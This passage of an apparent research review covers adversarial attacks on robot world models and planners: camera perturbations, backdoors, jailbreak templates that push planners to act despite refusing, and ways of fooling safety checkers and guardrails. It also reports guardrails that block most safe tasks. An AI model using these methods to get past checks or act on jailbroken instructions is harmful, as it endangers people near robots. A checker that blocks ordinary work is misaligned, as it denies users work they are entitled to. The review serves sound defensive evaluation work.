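No common type of robot carries all five sensors. Cars rarely have touch sensors, and a kitchen arm has no use for satellite positioning. An outdoor delivery robot with an arm would be a suitable test platform. Otherwise, the suite could use a car and a robot arm and report their results separately.

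With five sensors, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible sets of sensors to attack, including five single sensors and ten pairs. Testing every set on every task would take many runs. A reasonable minimum would be each sensor alone, plus the pairs that the robot cross-checks. For each pair, the suite should include one attack in which the false readings agree and one in which they don't, to show whether a defence only detects contradictions or can also handle false readings that agree.

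The suite would also have to specify what the attacker can physically do. An attacker who can change any number in the robot's memory will always win, so testing against one is little help in judging what someone standing on the pavement with a laser could do. The limits should include distance, line of sight, signal power, the number of devices, timing accuracy, and how long the attacker can aim at a moving robot. Ling and colleagues' measurements at different distances and angles are a good model because they show where an attack stops working.

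To find out how the harm develops, testers would record four errors in each trial:

- sensor error, the difference between the reading and the true value;
- state error, the difference between the robot's estimate of the scene and the real scene;
- prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual results of an action;
- motion error, the distance between the robot's path and its path without the attack.

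Suppose a false satellite signal shifts a delivery robot's reported position by 2 metres. If its inertial readings don't match the shift, the robot's estimate of its position may be off by only 20 cm, and it may stay on the pavement. If an attacker has also disturbed the inertial sensors, the estimate could be off by 2 metres, and the robot might predict a clear path where there is a road. Evaluators who record only whether the robot reached its destination cannot tell which sensor prevented an accident, or whether the robot was just lucky.

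These trials have to be closed-loop. Liu and colleagues note that an error in what a VLA sees changes its action, which changes its next view and can make the next error larger. A robot that moves closer to an object may also get a better view and correct itself. The suite would need control trials with no attack, and others with ordinary faults such as rain, dropped frames and poor satellite reception. Without them, a defence could score well by stopping the robot whenever two sensors disagreed.

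Some existing work could supply parts of this suite. RedPhys is modular, so other researchers can add tasks, attacks, defences and models, although its current cases are static images. EVA-VLA searches for the worst physical settings and follows the robot until it succeeds or fails. RIPA, an attack study in the Wuhan survey, covers a wider range of inputs. It sends malicious content through scene text, speech, and LiDAR or state data to a robot that uses the ROS 2 middleware.

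## World-model predictions under attack

Researchers have mostly studied attacks on world-model predictions in small simulated agents of the Dreamer type, which learn to act by practising inside their own world model. The benchmark ARB4WM, from June 2026, tests attacks on four such agents. Its main scores measure how well the agents do their tasks under attack, but not how wrong their predictions become.

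### How a Dreamer agent works

At each step, a Dreamer agent encodes the camera image oₜ as a list of numbers, eₜ = Enc(oₜ). It then updates its latent state, a compact summary of the situation. This state consists of a memory, hₜ, which the agent computes from its previous state and action, and an estimate, zₜ, of whatever the memory leaves uncertain.

The agent makes this estimate twice. It first predicts zₜ from the memory alone to get the prior, p(zₜ). It then corrects the prediction with the new encoded image to get the posterior, q(zₜ). If a robot arm has just tried to move 2 cm to the left, the prior puts the gripper 2 cm further left, but the image may show that it moved only 1.8 cm.

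To predict further ahead, the agent repeats the prediction step without images, starting each time from the last predicted state. During training, two components learn from these predicted sequences, called rollouts. The actor learns to choose actions, and the critic learns to estimate future reward. After training, the actor chooses each action directly from the current latent state, without comparing rollouts.

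An altered image can affect several actions, because the error enters the memory and the agent carries it into later steps. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, express the change in an action as a sum over all the altered images so far. In a simplified version with single numbers, the change is

Δaₜ ≈ Σ c · rᵗ⁻ᵏ · δₖ

where δₖ is the change to the image at step k, c is its immediate effect on the action, and r is the share of a disturbance that survives each memory update. If r is 0.7, about 17% of the effect remains after five steps. If r is above 1, the effect grows.

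### ARB4WM's five attacks

ARB4WM covers the original Dreamer and three variants (R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro), which differ mainly in how they learn to represent images. Ten of its 20 simulated tasks come from MetaWorld, in which a robot arm presses buttons, opens windows and slides plates. The other ten come from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC) and include balancing a pole, walking and catching a ball. Without an attack, the agents average 97–100% success on MetaWorld and 859–943 points out of 1,000 on DMC.

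The attacker has white-box access and perturbs the camera image, changing no pixel by more than ε. Three of the five attacks target the actor or the critic. Policy divergence pushes the actor's choices away from those it would make with a clean image, policy entropy makes the choices more random, and value suppression lowers the critic's estimate of future reward.

The other two attacks target the latent state. The latent-drift attack maximises

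‖zₜ − zₜ,clean‖² + ‖hₜ − hₜ,clean‖²

which is the squared distance between the agent's state and the state it would have had with clean images. If the attack moves one number in z from 0.4 to 0.7 and one in h from 1.0 to 1.4, the drift is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25.

The dynamics-consistency attack maximises

D_KL(q(zₜ) ‖ p(zₜ))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions match and increases as they become more different. The attack therefore makes the image conflict with the agent's prediction, for example by placing the gripper far to the right just after the arm has moved left. This mismatch could make the attack easier to detect, since a monitor can calculate the same divergence while the robot runs.

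### The robustness score and the results

An agent may cope with a faint perturbation and fail under a slightly stronger one, so ARB4WM tests several sizes, ε₀ to ε_K, and combines the task scores R into one number:

nAUC = [Σ ½ (R(εₖ) + R(εₖ₊₁)) · (εₖ₊₁ − εₖ)] / [(ε_K − ε₀) · C]

The constant C is 1 for MetaWorld and 1,000 for DMC. The result, the normalised area under the curve (nAUC), is the agent's average score across the range of sizes. For example, if an agent's success rate is 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at sizes of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, the area is 0.058, and dividing it by 0.12 gives an nAUC of 0.48.

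Zhang and colleagues call this score "clean-normalized", but they use the same C for every agent. Dreamer-Pro averages 859 points on DMC with no attack, so its nAUC would be only about 0.86 even if the attacks had no effect. Dividing by each agent's own clean score would distinguish fragile agents from unskilled ones.

The table gives the nAUC of two agents. The last column shows how often each attack did the most damage across all 80 combinations of agent and task.

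| Perturbation | R2-Dreamer, MetaWorld | R2-Dreamer, DMC | Dreamer-InfoNCE, MetaWorld | Dreamer-InfoNCE, DMC | Most damaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.819 | 0.930 | 0.763 | not counted |
| Policy divergence | 0.587 | 0.351 | 0.519 | 0.319 | 12 |
| Policy entropy | 0.468 | 0.381 | 0.436 | 0.304 | 28 |
| Value suppression | 0.497 | 0.350 | 0.427 | 0.313 | 32 |
| Latent drift | 0.597 | 0.391 | 0.571 | 0.354 | 4 |
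| Dynamics consistency | 0.651 | 0.421 | 0.656 | 0.382 | 4 |

R2-Dreamer had the best average on both sets of tasks, at 0.612 on MetaWorld and 0.452 on DMC. These averages include random noise, a control rather than an attack. Without it, they fall to 0.560 and 0.379. Dreamer-Pro was the weakest agent, and random noise alone reduced its nAUC on MetaWorld to 0.626.

Value suppression succeeds even though the critic does not choose actions after training. The critic and the actor take the same latent state as input, so a perturbation that lowers the critic's estimate probably disrupts the actor too. A benchmark that attacked only the actor would have missed the most damaging attack in half of the 80 cases.

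The two attacks on the latent state did the most damage in only eight cases. A large shift in the latent state may involve details that do not matter to the task, so the attack that distorts the state most does not necessarily reduce the agent's reward the most.

An attacker may not need the victim's weights. On one DMC task, Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on one agent and applied them to the other three. Perturbations from Dreamer-InfoNCE lowered the other agents' nAUC to about 0.24, and those from the original Dreamer to about 0.45. The four agents are closely related and had the same training budget, so this is only weak evidence that attacks transfer between different types of world model.

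### When the attack happens

On four DMC tasks, Zhang and colleagues also varied which frames they attacked. The averages below again include random noise.

| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.581 | 0.512 |
| First half of the episode | 0.749 | 0.681 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.808 | 0.792 |
| Every second frame | 0.771 | 0.730 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.937 | 0.909 |
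| Every sixth frame | 0.955 | 0.932 |

Attacking the first half of a trial did more damage than attacking the second, although both attacks altered the same number of frames. Zhang and colleagues conclude that early errors stay in the agent's memory and affect later decisions. That is plausible, but the agent's physical state can also prolong the damage. A simulated walker that falls during the attack is still on the ground when the attack stops, even if its latent state is then accurate. Resetting the memory halfway through some trials would help separate the two effects.

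The results for scattered frames suggest that these agents recover quickly. When the attack hit every fourth frame, R2-Dreamer scored close to the 0.954 it got with random noise on the same frames. A single corrupted frame can affect later steps, but in these tasks the agents seem to correct most of the error within three clean frames.

### Recovery and the adaptive gap

ARB4WM tests three simple defences that process the image before the agent receives it: JPEG compression, a median filter, which smooths out isolated pixels, and added Gaussian noise. It measures the share of the lost performance that a defence restores:

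recovery = (defended − attacked) / (clean − attacked)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 98% of trials with no attack, 20% under attack, and 45% under attack with a defence. Recovery is (0.45 − 0.20) / (0.98 − 0.20) = 0.32. If an adaptive attacker cuts the defended success rate to 25%, recovery falls to (0.25 − 0.20) / (0.98 − 0.20) = 0.06. The adaptive gap is the difference between the two recoveries, here 0.26.

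Across eight tasks, compression and the median filter restored the most performance against an attacker who ignored them, but they also had larger adaptive gaps. Gaussian noise had a small gap only because it restored little performance, and it sometimes reduced performance further. A small gap therefore indicates a good defence only when recovery is also high.

Filtering helped most when the arm had to slide a plate, perhaps because the plate and the goal remain recognisable in a blurred image. It helped least with balancing a pole, where blurring can hide the thin pole.

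Recovery can be misleading when an attack does little harm. If the clean score is 0.98, the attacked score 0.96 and the defended score 0.94, recovery is −1, even though the defence lowered the score by only 0.02. Averaging such values with results from strong attacks could make a nearly harmless filter look very bad.

### Searching for stronger attacks

ARB4WM computes each perturbation in either one step or ten, with fixed settings. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a search program to select the type of attack, the perturbation size, the number of steps and how to divide the effort between frames for each task. The search starts from settings that worked on similar tasks, and a language model then proposes changes based on each trial's results.

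They tested it on DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, in 26 Atari games and 20 DMC tasks. Their main measure is the normalised loss of reward,

(J_clean − J_attacked) / (|J_clean| + 1)

where J is the average total reward in an episode. The loss can exceed 1 if the attacked agent's reward becomes negative, as in Pong, where it reached 1.97.

| Search method | Atari | DMC |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.446 | 0.352 |
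| Adapted version of Claudini | 0.497 | 0.319 |
| WMAttack | 1.034 | 0.682 |

WMAttack roughly doubled the average loss achieved by Claudini, an automated system for finding attacks on language models. It found the strongest attack of the three methods in 24 of the 26 Atari games and 18 of the 20 DMC tasks. One game, PrivateEye, inflates the Atari average with a loss of 7.146. Without that game, the average is about 0.42 for Claudini and 0.79 for WMAttack.

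A robustness score depends on the best attack the tester found. On a DMC task in which an arm must reach a small target, random search and Claudini caused losses of only 0.064 and 0.093, while WMAttack caused a loss of 0.860. A tester who had used only the first two would have judged the agent almost immune. Both of those weaker methods were automated searches, and a few hand-picked settings could easily miss more. ARB4WM's scores may overstate its agents' robustness for the same reason.

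Relying on one type of attack would also be risky. APGD-CE was the strongest attack in 17 of the 26 games, while FAB was the strongest in 14 of the 20 DMC tasks.

Some of WMAttack's advantage may come from larger perturbations, because its search also chooses their size. Guo and colleagues list a range of 2 to 20 brightness levels out of 255, yet six of the best Atari attacks used 22 or 26. WMAttack also ran for about twice as long as the other methods on DMC. No method lowered the agent's score in the game Freeway, which could mean that the agent resisted every attack or that its score was already zero.

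The two benchmarks could complement each other. A tester could search for the strongest attack at each fixed perturbation size and then calculate nAUC from the results.

### False maps and object boxes in driving models

Dreamer agents predict compact latent states, while many driving world models generate video. Developers use these driving models to create rare traffic scenes for training and testing. The models often take as input a detailed road map and 3D boxes that mark each vehicle's position and size, so an attacker who alters this data can change the generated scene.

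*When World Models Dream Wrong* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack called PhysCond-WMA on two world models, DriveDreamer and DriveDreamer2. The attacker needs full access to the model and tries to change the meaning of the generated video without lowering its visual quality. In one example a green light turned red, and in another an oncoming bus became a truck.

GPT-5 and twenty volunteers with driving experience rated the videos for three kinds of damage: unrecognisable road users or signs, impossible motion, and inappropriate responses to danger. An attack counted as successful if the average damage score was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows success rates when the attacker aimed for a particular change.

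| Model | Human raters | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| DriveDreamer | 41% | 19% |
| DriveDreamer2 | 55% | 30% |

On DriveDreamer2, attacks that altered only the map or only the boxes succeeded in about 40% of cases, according to human ratings. The Fréchet Video Distance, a standard measure of video quality, got only about 1% worse under the full attack, so a visual quality check would probably have missed it. Guo and colleagues think that GPT-5 overlooked changes that unfold over several frames. However, they do not give success rates for unattacked videos. These models can make objects vanish even without an attack, so some of the apparent successes may be ordinary errors.

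The attacked videos also harmed other systems. A 3D object detector trained without generated frames had an average precision of 30.2. Adding 800 clean generated frames to its training data raised this to 30.9, but adding attacked frames from DriveDreamer instead lowered it to 29.8. In a planning test on recorded drives, the collision rate rose from 0.15% to 0.19%.

### Measuring the predicted future

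In a July 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues found no benchmark for world-model predictions under attack. ARB4WM, which appeared a month earlier, attacks the latent dynamics and records the prior and the posterior during each trial. But its main scores measure task return, as WMAttack's do, so neither benchmark contradicts the survey.

Return is a poor substitute for prediction error, because either can change without the other. *BadWAM* (2026) attacks models that generate actions and an imagined future together. Its strongest attack changes only the actions, and it cut one model's task success from 96.5% to 43.1%. *BadDreamer* (2026) targets the predictions of driving models, using a backdoor that can delete a nearby road user from the predicted scene. The car might still finish its route safely if the deleted road user were a pedestrian who stayed on the pavement.

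In *BadWorld*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2026) attack world models by making a faint change to the single image from which a model generates a video, without knowing which movements the user will choose. They score the predicted video itself for visual quality and for whether the scene keeps a consistent 3D shape. They found no established benchmark, so they built two sets of 100 images, one of landscapes for the model Astra and one of video-game frames for Matrix-Game 2.0.

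On Astra, image quality fell from 0.690 to 0.513, and geometric inconsistency rose from 0.151 to 0.264. Random noise of similar strength changed neither score by more than 0.01. The attacked videos often turned into grey noise, so an automatic quality check might detect them. PhysCond-WMA is harder to detect because its videos still look normal. A benchmark that measured only visual quality would therefore reward defences against the more obvious attack.

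The survey's statement became at least partly out of date in October 2026, when *Across Viewpoints and Time* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduced a reusable test of printed patterns. The test includes 605 kitchen clips, 328 clips of people handling objects and 348 clips that the team recorded with real printed patterns. The data set marks where a flat surface appears in each frame and what hides it, so other researchers can insert a new pattern and compare it under the same conditions.

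In the main prediction test, a model watches a kitchen clip and forecasts the person's next action. The attack made 41.1% of previously correct forecasts wrong on clips the attacker had not used, compared with 5.4% for a random pattern. Across models, the rate ranged from 26.1% for V-JEPA2-L to 67.1% for V-JEPA2.1-B. Xia and colleagues also compare one model's generated frames with the real ones. But the clips show people, not robots, and forecasting that someone will open a drawer is different from predicting what happens if a robot pulls the handle.

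Two benchmarks for robot video models come closer to addressing that question, but neither includes computed perturbations. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) tests whether predicted manipulation is physically consistent and whether a robot could carry it out. *RoboTrustBench* (2026) contains 1,207 image-instruction pairs, some of which might lead a model to invent a missing object or show a robot causing harm.

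| Test | What changes | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARB4WM | Camera frames | Task return |
| WMAttack | Camera frames | Loss of task return |
| PhysCond-WMA | Map and box data | Ratings of the video; effects on detection and planning |
| BadWorld | Starting image | Video quality and geometric consistency |
| Xia and colleagues | Printed pattern in the scene | Wrong forecasts; frame error for one model |
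| RoboTrustBench | Instructions | Whether the video is faithful, plausible and safe |

A fuller benchmark would need two measures that Liu and colleagues propose. Rollout divergence can show how far an attack moves a prediction, and next-state error shows how far the prediction is from the truth. Suppose a mug will end up 30 cm from the edge of a table. If an attack moves the prediction from 32 cm to 28 cm, the prediction shifts by 4 cm but its error stays at 2 cm. If the attack moves it to 45 cm instead, the error grows to 15 cm.

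The tester would also have to keep the actions fixed, or a change in the robot's choice would look like an error in its prediction. In ARB4WM's simulators, a tester could save the state of a task, run a set series of actions, and compare the outcome with the attacked model's prediction for those actions. Predicted rewards would be easy to check. Checking predicted positions would require turning the latent state back into an image, which the original Dreamer can do but R2-Dreamer cannot.

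Backdoored world models need separate tests. *When the World Lies* (2026) trains its backdoored models to preserve their rollouts on clean images. In *TrojanWorld*, the trigger continues to affect the imagined future after disappearing from view, and no defence in the paper fully removed the backdoor without harming normal performance.

The largest gap for video world models is the lack of a closed-loop test in which a robot plans with attacked rollouts and the tester compares each rollout with what actually happens. Neither BadWorld nor the study of maps and boxes tests a defence, and both give the attacker full access to the model. Clean frames seem to correct a Dreamer agent's latent state quickly, but it is unclear whether later camera images would correct a corrupted video rollout as quickly. *TRAP* (2026) instead attacks how a planner ranks its rollouts.

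## Unsafe plans and the checks on them

A robot that sees its surroundings correctly can still carry out a dangerous plan. An attacker may have given it instructions that led to the plan, tampered with the scores it uses to compare plans, or caused the checker that should have blocked the plan to approve it. Several benchmarks test how robots respond to dangerous instructions, and one from October 2026 compares checkers. Attacks on the scores have so far appeared only in separate papers.

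### How a robot settles on a plan

A language-model planner usually writes a single plan in response to an instruction. A planner with a world model instead considers many sequences of actions, predicts a rollout for each and chooses

a* = arg max J(s, a, g)

Here s is the estimated state of the world, a is a candidate sequence, g is the goal and J is a score, such as the total predicted reward. A robot with a runtime safety checker acts only when the predicted risk R(s, a) is below a threshold τ.

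Suppose the kitchen robot has to carry a full kettle to the table. It gives the route around a stool a score of 0.82 and the route across a toddler's play mat 0.79, so it goes around the stool. An attacker who rewords the instruction changes g, and the robot may try to pour the water onto the mat. An attacker who lowers the first route's score by 0.05 changes the ranking, and the robot chooses the route across the mat. The checker could still block that route, unless the attacker also lowers the checker's risk estimate below τ.

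In their survey of world-model security, Liu and colleagues describe four ways to mislead a checker that relies on a world model. An attacker can hide an obstacle from its sensors, distort its predictions, change the safety rules it applies, or make it overconfident in an unfamiliar situation. In their example, a sticker near a glass door corrupts a robot's view, and the checker approves a path through the door. Testing only the robot's policy could miss this weakness, because the checker may be easier to fool than the policy.

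### Benchmarks without a jailbreak

The oldest of the main benchmarks, *SafeBench* (2022), tests driving algorithms. It generates 2,352 traffic scenarios by controlling pedestrians, nearby vehicles, the road layout and traffic lights, then scores the algorithms on several measures. Other road users may behave dangerously, but nobody tampers with the car's inputs or with how it ranks its options. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li et al.) describes attacks of that kind. Some alter the recorded paths of other vehicles to make a car's predictions as wrong as possible, and others corrupt the maps used for prediction.

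*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine planning systems for household robots on 750 tasks in the simulator AI2-THOR. Of these tasks, 450 are hazardous and 300 are safe ones for comparison. Most of the hazardous tasks are detailed requests, such as breaking a vase. Another 100 describe a danger at four levels of abstraction, from "causing harm to property" to putting eggs in a microwave and turning it on. The last 50 are long tasks that become dangerous only if the robot forgets a precaution, such as turning off a stove burner within two steps.

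Yin and colleagues score each detailed task twice. A program checks the final state of the objects, and GPT-4 judges whether the plan would have worked, because the simulator, AI2-THOR, cannot represent some results, such as a wet floor. The two scores often differ. The planner Lota-Bench completed 60% of the detailed hazardous tasks according to the program and 38% according to GPT-4. For another planner, MLDT, the figures were 54% and 69%.

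With GPT-4 as the language model, six of the nine systems refused none of the detailed hazardous tasks, and the highest refusal rate was 10%. Replacing GPT-4 with open models changed the average by less than 3 percentage points. These results date from December 2024, and developers have since replaced the models tested, but the LBJ-Bench results show that newer agents also comply often.

SafePlan-Bench tests something different, because its instructions are harmless. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, collected 2,027 everyday tasks that a careless robot could make dangerous, in eight hazard categories. For example, a robot may cook a meal and leave the stove on, or clean a floor by pouring cleaner directly onto it. A plan counts as safe only if

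c_proc(a₁, s₀) ∧ … ∧ c_proc(aₙ, sₙ₋₁) ∧ c_term(sₙ)

is true. The term c_proc checks each action in the state where it happens, c_term checks the final state, and ∧ means "and", so one failure makes the whole plan unsafe. Both checks use fixed rules. This makes the scores repeatable, but a danger that no rule covers will count as safe.

The better of two planners based on GPT-4 produced safe plans for 83.25% of the tasks. Dangerous final states were much more common than dangerous actions. Huang and colleagues also trained small open models on pairs of safe and unsafe plans, giving more weight to the steps after the two plans diverge. The best of these models reached 86.38%, about 3 points above the better GPT-4 planner. The paper's headline gain of 8.55 to 15.22 points comes from an easier set of tasks and counts only plans that achieved their goal.

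*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar benchmark, IS-Bench, with 161 household scenarios and 388 risks. IS-Bench checks whether a robot takes its precautions in the right order. Asking the planners to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks. The review also notes that such benchmarks mostly use household simulators, so they provide little evidence about robot safety in a warehouse or a hospital.

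### AGENTSAFE and its jailbreaks

*AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) adds an attacker who rewords the instructions. It contains 1,350 hazardous instructions for 45 AI2-THOR scenes, divided equally among harm to people, to the surroundings and to the robot itself. Applying six jailbreak methods to each one produced 8,100 altered instructions, and 450 harmless instructions serve as a control.

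The benchmark scores perception, planning and execution separately. The table shows averages over the three types of harm, and "carried out" means the simulator executed the plan successfully.

| Model | Refused, plain request | Refused, jailbreak | Carried out, plain request | Carried out, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-9B | 50% | 30% | 4% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18% | 38% | 11% | 4% |
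| GPT-4o | 39% | 60% | 12% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| Grok 2 Vision | 24% | 28% | 10% | 11% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks significantly reduced refusals, but their figures show this only for GLM. The other four models refused more often after a jailbreak, and every model except Grok carried out fewer harmful tasks. Some of the methods disguise the request in a cipher or a less common language, which may have triggered refusals or left the models unable to make a plan. The table averages all six methods, so a particular one could still work well. But the jailbreak results alone would hide the fact that plain requests were usually more dangerous.

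Low execution rates do not always indicate safety either. GLM was mostly incapable, carrying out only 5% of the harmless instructions, compared with 64–70% for the other models. A plan can also fail because it calls for an action the simulator does not support.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, by Li and colleagues, concludes from AGENTSAFE that many agents perceive hazards but fail to plan safely. The perception score in the June 2025 AGENTSAFE paper cannot support this, because it measures only whether the agent named the right objects. An agent that lists a fork and a microwave may not have noticed that they are dangerous together.

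| Benchmark | Date | Attacker | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | June 2022 | None; dangerous traffic | Driving performance and risk |
| SafeAgentBench | December 2024 | None beyond the user's harmful request | Refusal; harmful result |
| SafePlan-Bench | April 2025 | None; harmless requests | Each action and the final state |
| AGENTSAFE | June 2025 | Six jailbreak methods | Objects recognised; refusal; execution |

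### A comparison of guardrails

A guardrail is separate software that inspects a robot's instructions, plans or actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Developers often report how accurately a guardrail classifies text. For example, *Advancing Embodied Agent Security* (2025) introduces a filter called Pinpoint and a set of drone instructions in seven risk categories. Pinpoint averaged 94.58% accuracy and took 0.002 seconds per instruction. Such a score does not measure how much physical harm the filter would prevent.

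Wang, Wang and colleagues measured that harm in simulation in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (October 2026). Their benchmark uses 300 unsafe and 300 safe tasks from SafeAgentBench, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 as planners. They kept the planner and simulator fixed and attached one guardrail at a time, so that differences in the results would come from the guardrail.

Each unsafe task came with five jailbreaks. Three are templates from BadRobot, which place the request in a fictional setting, tell the planner to output actions even if it refuses in words, or describe the harmful act in innocent terms. The other two are RoboPAIR, which uses a language model to revise the request repeatedly, and POEX, which adds computed text to the end of the request.

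The six guardrails differ in what they check and how. Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are models trained to recognise danger, and can check either the instruction or the finished plan. MADRA has several language-model agents debate the instruction. RoboGuard turns safety rules into formal logic, checks the plan against them and requests a new plan if the first breaks one. AgentSpec applies fixed rules before every action. RoboSafe also checks every action, with help from a language model.

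The table covers the text-only versions. Harm is the share of unsafe tasks that ended in the harmful result, averaged over the five attacks.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Harm, GPT-4o | Harm, DeepSeek | Safe tasks blocked, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | 41.9% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Instruction | 20.1% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Plan | 21.2% | 20.2% | 18.4% |
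| EMBGuard | Instruction | 19.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| EMBGuard | Plan | 19.6% | 18.2% | 26.8% |
| MADRA | Instruction | 13.4% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| RoboGuard | Plan | 23.9% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 35.6% | 31.6% | 3.7% |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 5.8% | 15.1% | 74.9% |

Every guardrail reduced harm. With GPT-4o, the relative reduction ranged from about a quarter for AgentSpec to 88% for RoboSafe. But RoboSafe blocked almost everything with that model, stepping in during 93% of the attacks and 91% of the safe tasks. This is a simpler explanation for its result than the one Wang and colleagues give, which is that it checks each action just before the robot performs it. Llama Guard distinguished attacks from safe tasks much better when it checked instructions, stepping in during 60% of the attacks and 2.7% of the safe tasks.

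Guardrails make a robot less useful when they block safe tasks. The GPT-4o robot completed 64.8% of the safe tasks with no guardrail, 63.8% with AgentSpec, 53.0% with Llama Guard checking plans, 45.8% with EMBGuard checking plans and 11.3% with RoboSafe.

With DeepSeek, RoboGuard intervened in only 7.3% of the attacks, yet harm fell by 18 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute the reduction to RoboGuard's requests for new plans, but so few interventions could not have prevented that much harm. Either the count leaves out some interventions, or another part of RoboGuard's set-up changed the plans.

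Guardrails were more lenient when they received the robot's camera image along with the instruction. Harm rose from 20.1% to 28.6% with Llama Guard and from 19.7% to 32.4% with EMBGuard, while false alarms fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that an image full of ordinary household objects dilutes the warning signs in the text. But the danger in these tasks is fairly explicit in the text, which favours text-only guardrails. An image could matter more when the instruction sounds harmless but the scene makes it dangerous, as when a robot is asked to light a candle that is next to a curtain.

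Each guardrail's miss rate also varies widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. When Llama Guard checked instructions for the GPT-4o robot, it missed 67% of the innocently worded requests but 15% of RoboPAIR's. EMBGuard missed 65% of RoboPAIR's requests but 8% of those that told the planner to ignore its own refusal. Choosing different attacks could therefore reverse the ranking of these two guardrails.

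A check on the instruction can stop an attack before the planner starts, but a check on each action may stop it only after the robot has carried out part of the plan. On safe tasks, AgentSpec's fixed rules took almost no time and the trained classifiers took less than a second per task. RoboGuard took 7.6 seconds, MADRA 9.7 and RoboSafe 22.8.

Wang and colleagues rank the guardrails by the average of five scores for defence, usefulness and speed. With both planners, Llama Guard, used to check text instructions, ranks first and RoboSafe ranks last. The average weights all five scores equally, but the owner of a robot that handles boiling water might care more about harm than speed.

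The paper gives no harm rate for the same unsafe requests without a jailbreak. Since the planners in SafeAgentBench rarely refused plain requests, much of the 47.7% may not be due to the jailbreaks. The attacks also target the planner rather than the guardrail, so an attacker who knew which guardrail was in use and adapted to it might get past it more often. RoboJailBench (May 2026) also covers attacks and defences for robots, but Wang and colleagues class it with benchmarks that evaluate the robot's own model rather than an attached guardrail.

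### Attacks on the ranking

*TRAP* (May 2026) tries to change which predicted future looks best to the robot, without changing its goal as a jailbreak would. The attacker uses full access to the world model to compute a small patch, then places it in the camera image. The paper calls this a backdoor, but this report classes it as an adversarial patch because the attack doesn't modify the model.

The attack compares the score of each predicted step with and without the patch:

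ΔJ = J_patch − J_clean

It then selects the steps that scored highest without the patch and adjusts the patch to make their ΔJ as negative as possible. The reasoning is that a few high-scoring futures decide what the robot does, so the attacker can ignore the rest. Extra terms in the calculation penalise score increases and excessive reductions. Removing the focus on high-scoring steps almost eliminated the patch's effect.

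The main tests used TD-MPC2, which compares rollouts while it runs, and DreamerV3, which, like the Dreamer agents in ARB4WM, does not. Only the TD-MPC2 tests therefore involve a ranking of rollouts that the robot uses as it acts. The table shows the average reward loss and the attack success rate (ASR) on some of the tasks.

| Agent and task | Loss, random patch | ASR, random patch | Loss, TRAP | ASR, TRAP |
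|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, hopper-hop | 51% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| TD-MPC2, cheetah-run | 9% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| TD-MPC2, walker-walk | 2% | 64% | 92% | 100% |
| DreamerV3, cheetah-run | 0% | 46% | 23% | 100% |
| DreamerV3, walker-walk | 0% | 48% | 19% | 100% |
| DreamerV3, Breakout | 97% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

TRAP is clearly strong against TD-MPC2, but attack success rate (ASR) is a poor way to show it. The attack counts as successful in an episode if the reward is at all lower than without the patch. A patch with no effect would therefore score about 50% because of ordinary variation in reward, as the random patch does on two of the DreamerV3 tasks. TRAP scores 100% both when it destroys TD-MPC2's ability to walk and when it reduces DreamerV3's reward by less than a fifth. In Breakout and the other Atari games, a random patch did nearly as much damage as TRAP, so those results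 provide little evidence about ranking.

A patch can lower scores without changing the ranking. If it took 3 points off every candidate, the robot would make the same choice. A chart in the paper shows many predicted futures changing rank under TRAP's patch, which supports the paper's explanation. A matching chart for the random patch would have shown whether this reordering is specific to TRAP.

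### Why attacks need the same candidates

The result of a ranking attack depends on which candidates the planner ranks. Suppose two teams test the same attack, which shuffles the ranking at random, on planners with ten candidate routes. The robot would choose a dangerous route 10% of the time if one of the ten were dangerous, and 50% of the time if five were. The team with five dangerous routes would therefore report a success rate five times as high for the same attack.

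The gap between the top routes' scores also matters. If the safest route leads by 0.01, almost any disturbance can displace it, while displacing one that leads by 0.30 takes a much stronger attack. Altering the camera image may also change which routes the robot considers. The robot might then choose an unsafe route because its list contained no safe one, even if it ranked the list correctly.

Liu and colleagues list a shared set of candidate action sequences as missing. Such a set would give every planner the same starting scenes and sequences, along with the true result of each sequence from a simulator. Testers could then count how often an attack made a planner rank a dangerous sequence first, and measure how much worse the chosen sequence was than the best one. They would still need a second test in which planners generate their own candidates, because some planners improve their candidates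 as they search and might recover from an early mistake.

### When the prediction and the action disagree

Checking a predicted future works only if the robot then does what it predicted. *BadWAM* (July 2026) attacks this link in world-action models, which predict and act together. The attacker intercepts the digital camera stream and adds a faint change, using only the model's outputs to find one that works. One version of the attack maximises

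D_act − λ · D_future

where D_act is the change in the actions, D_future is the change in the predicted future, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping the prediction intact. With λ at zero, the attack only disrupts the actions.

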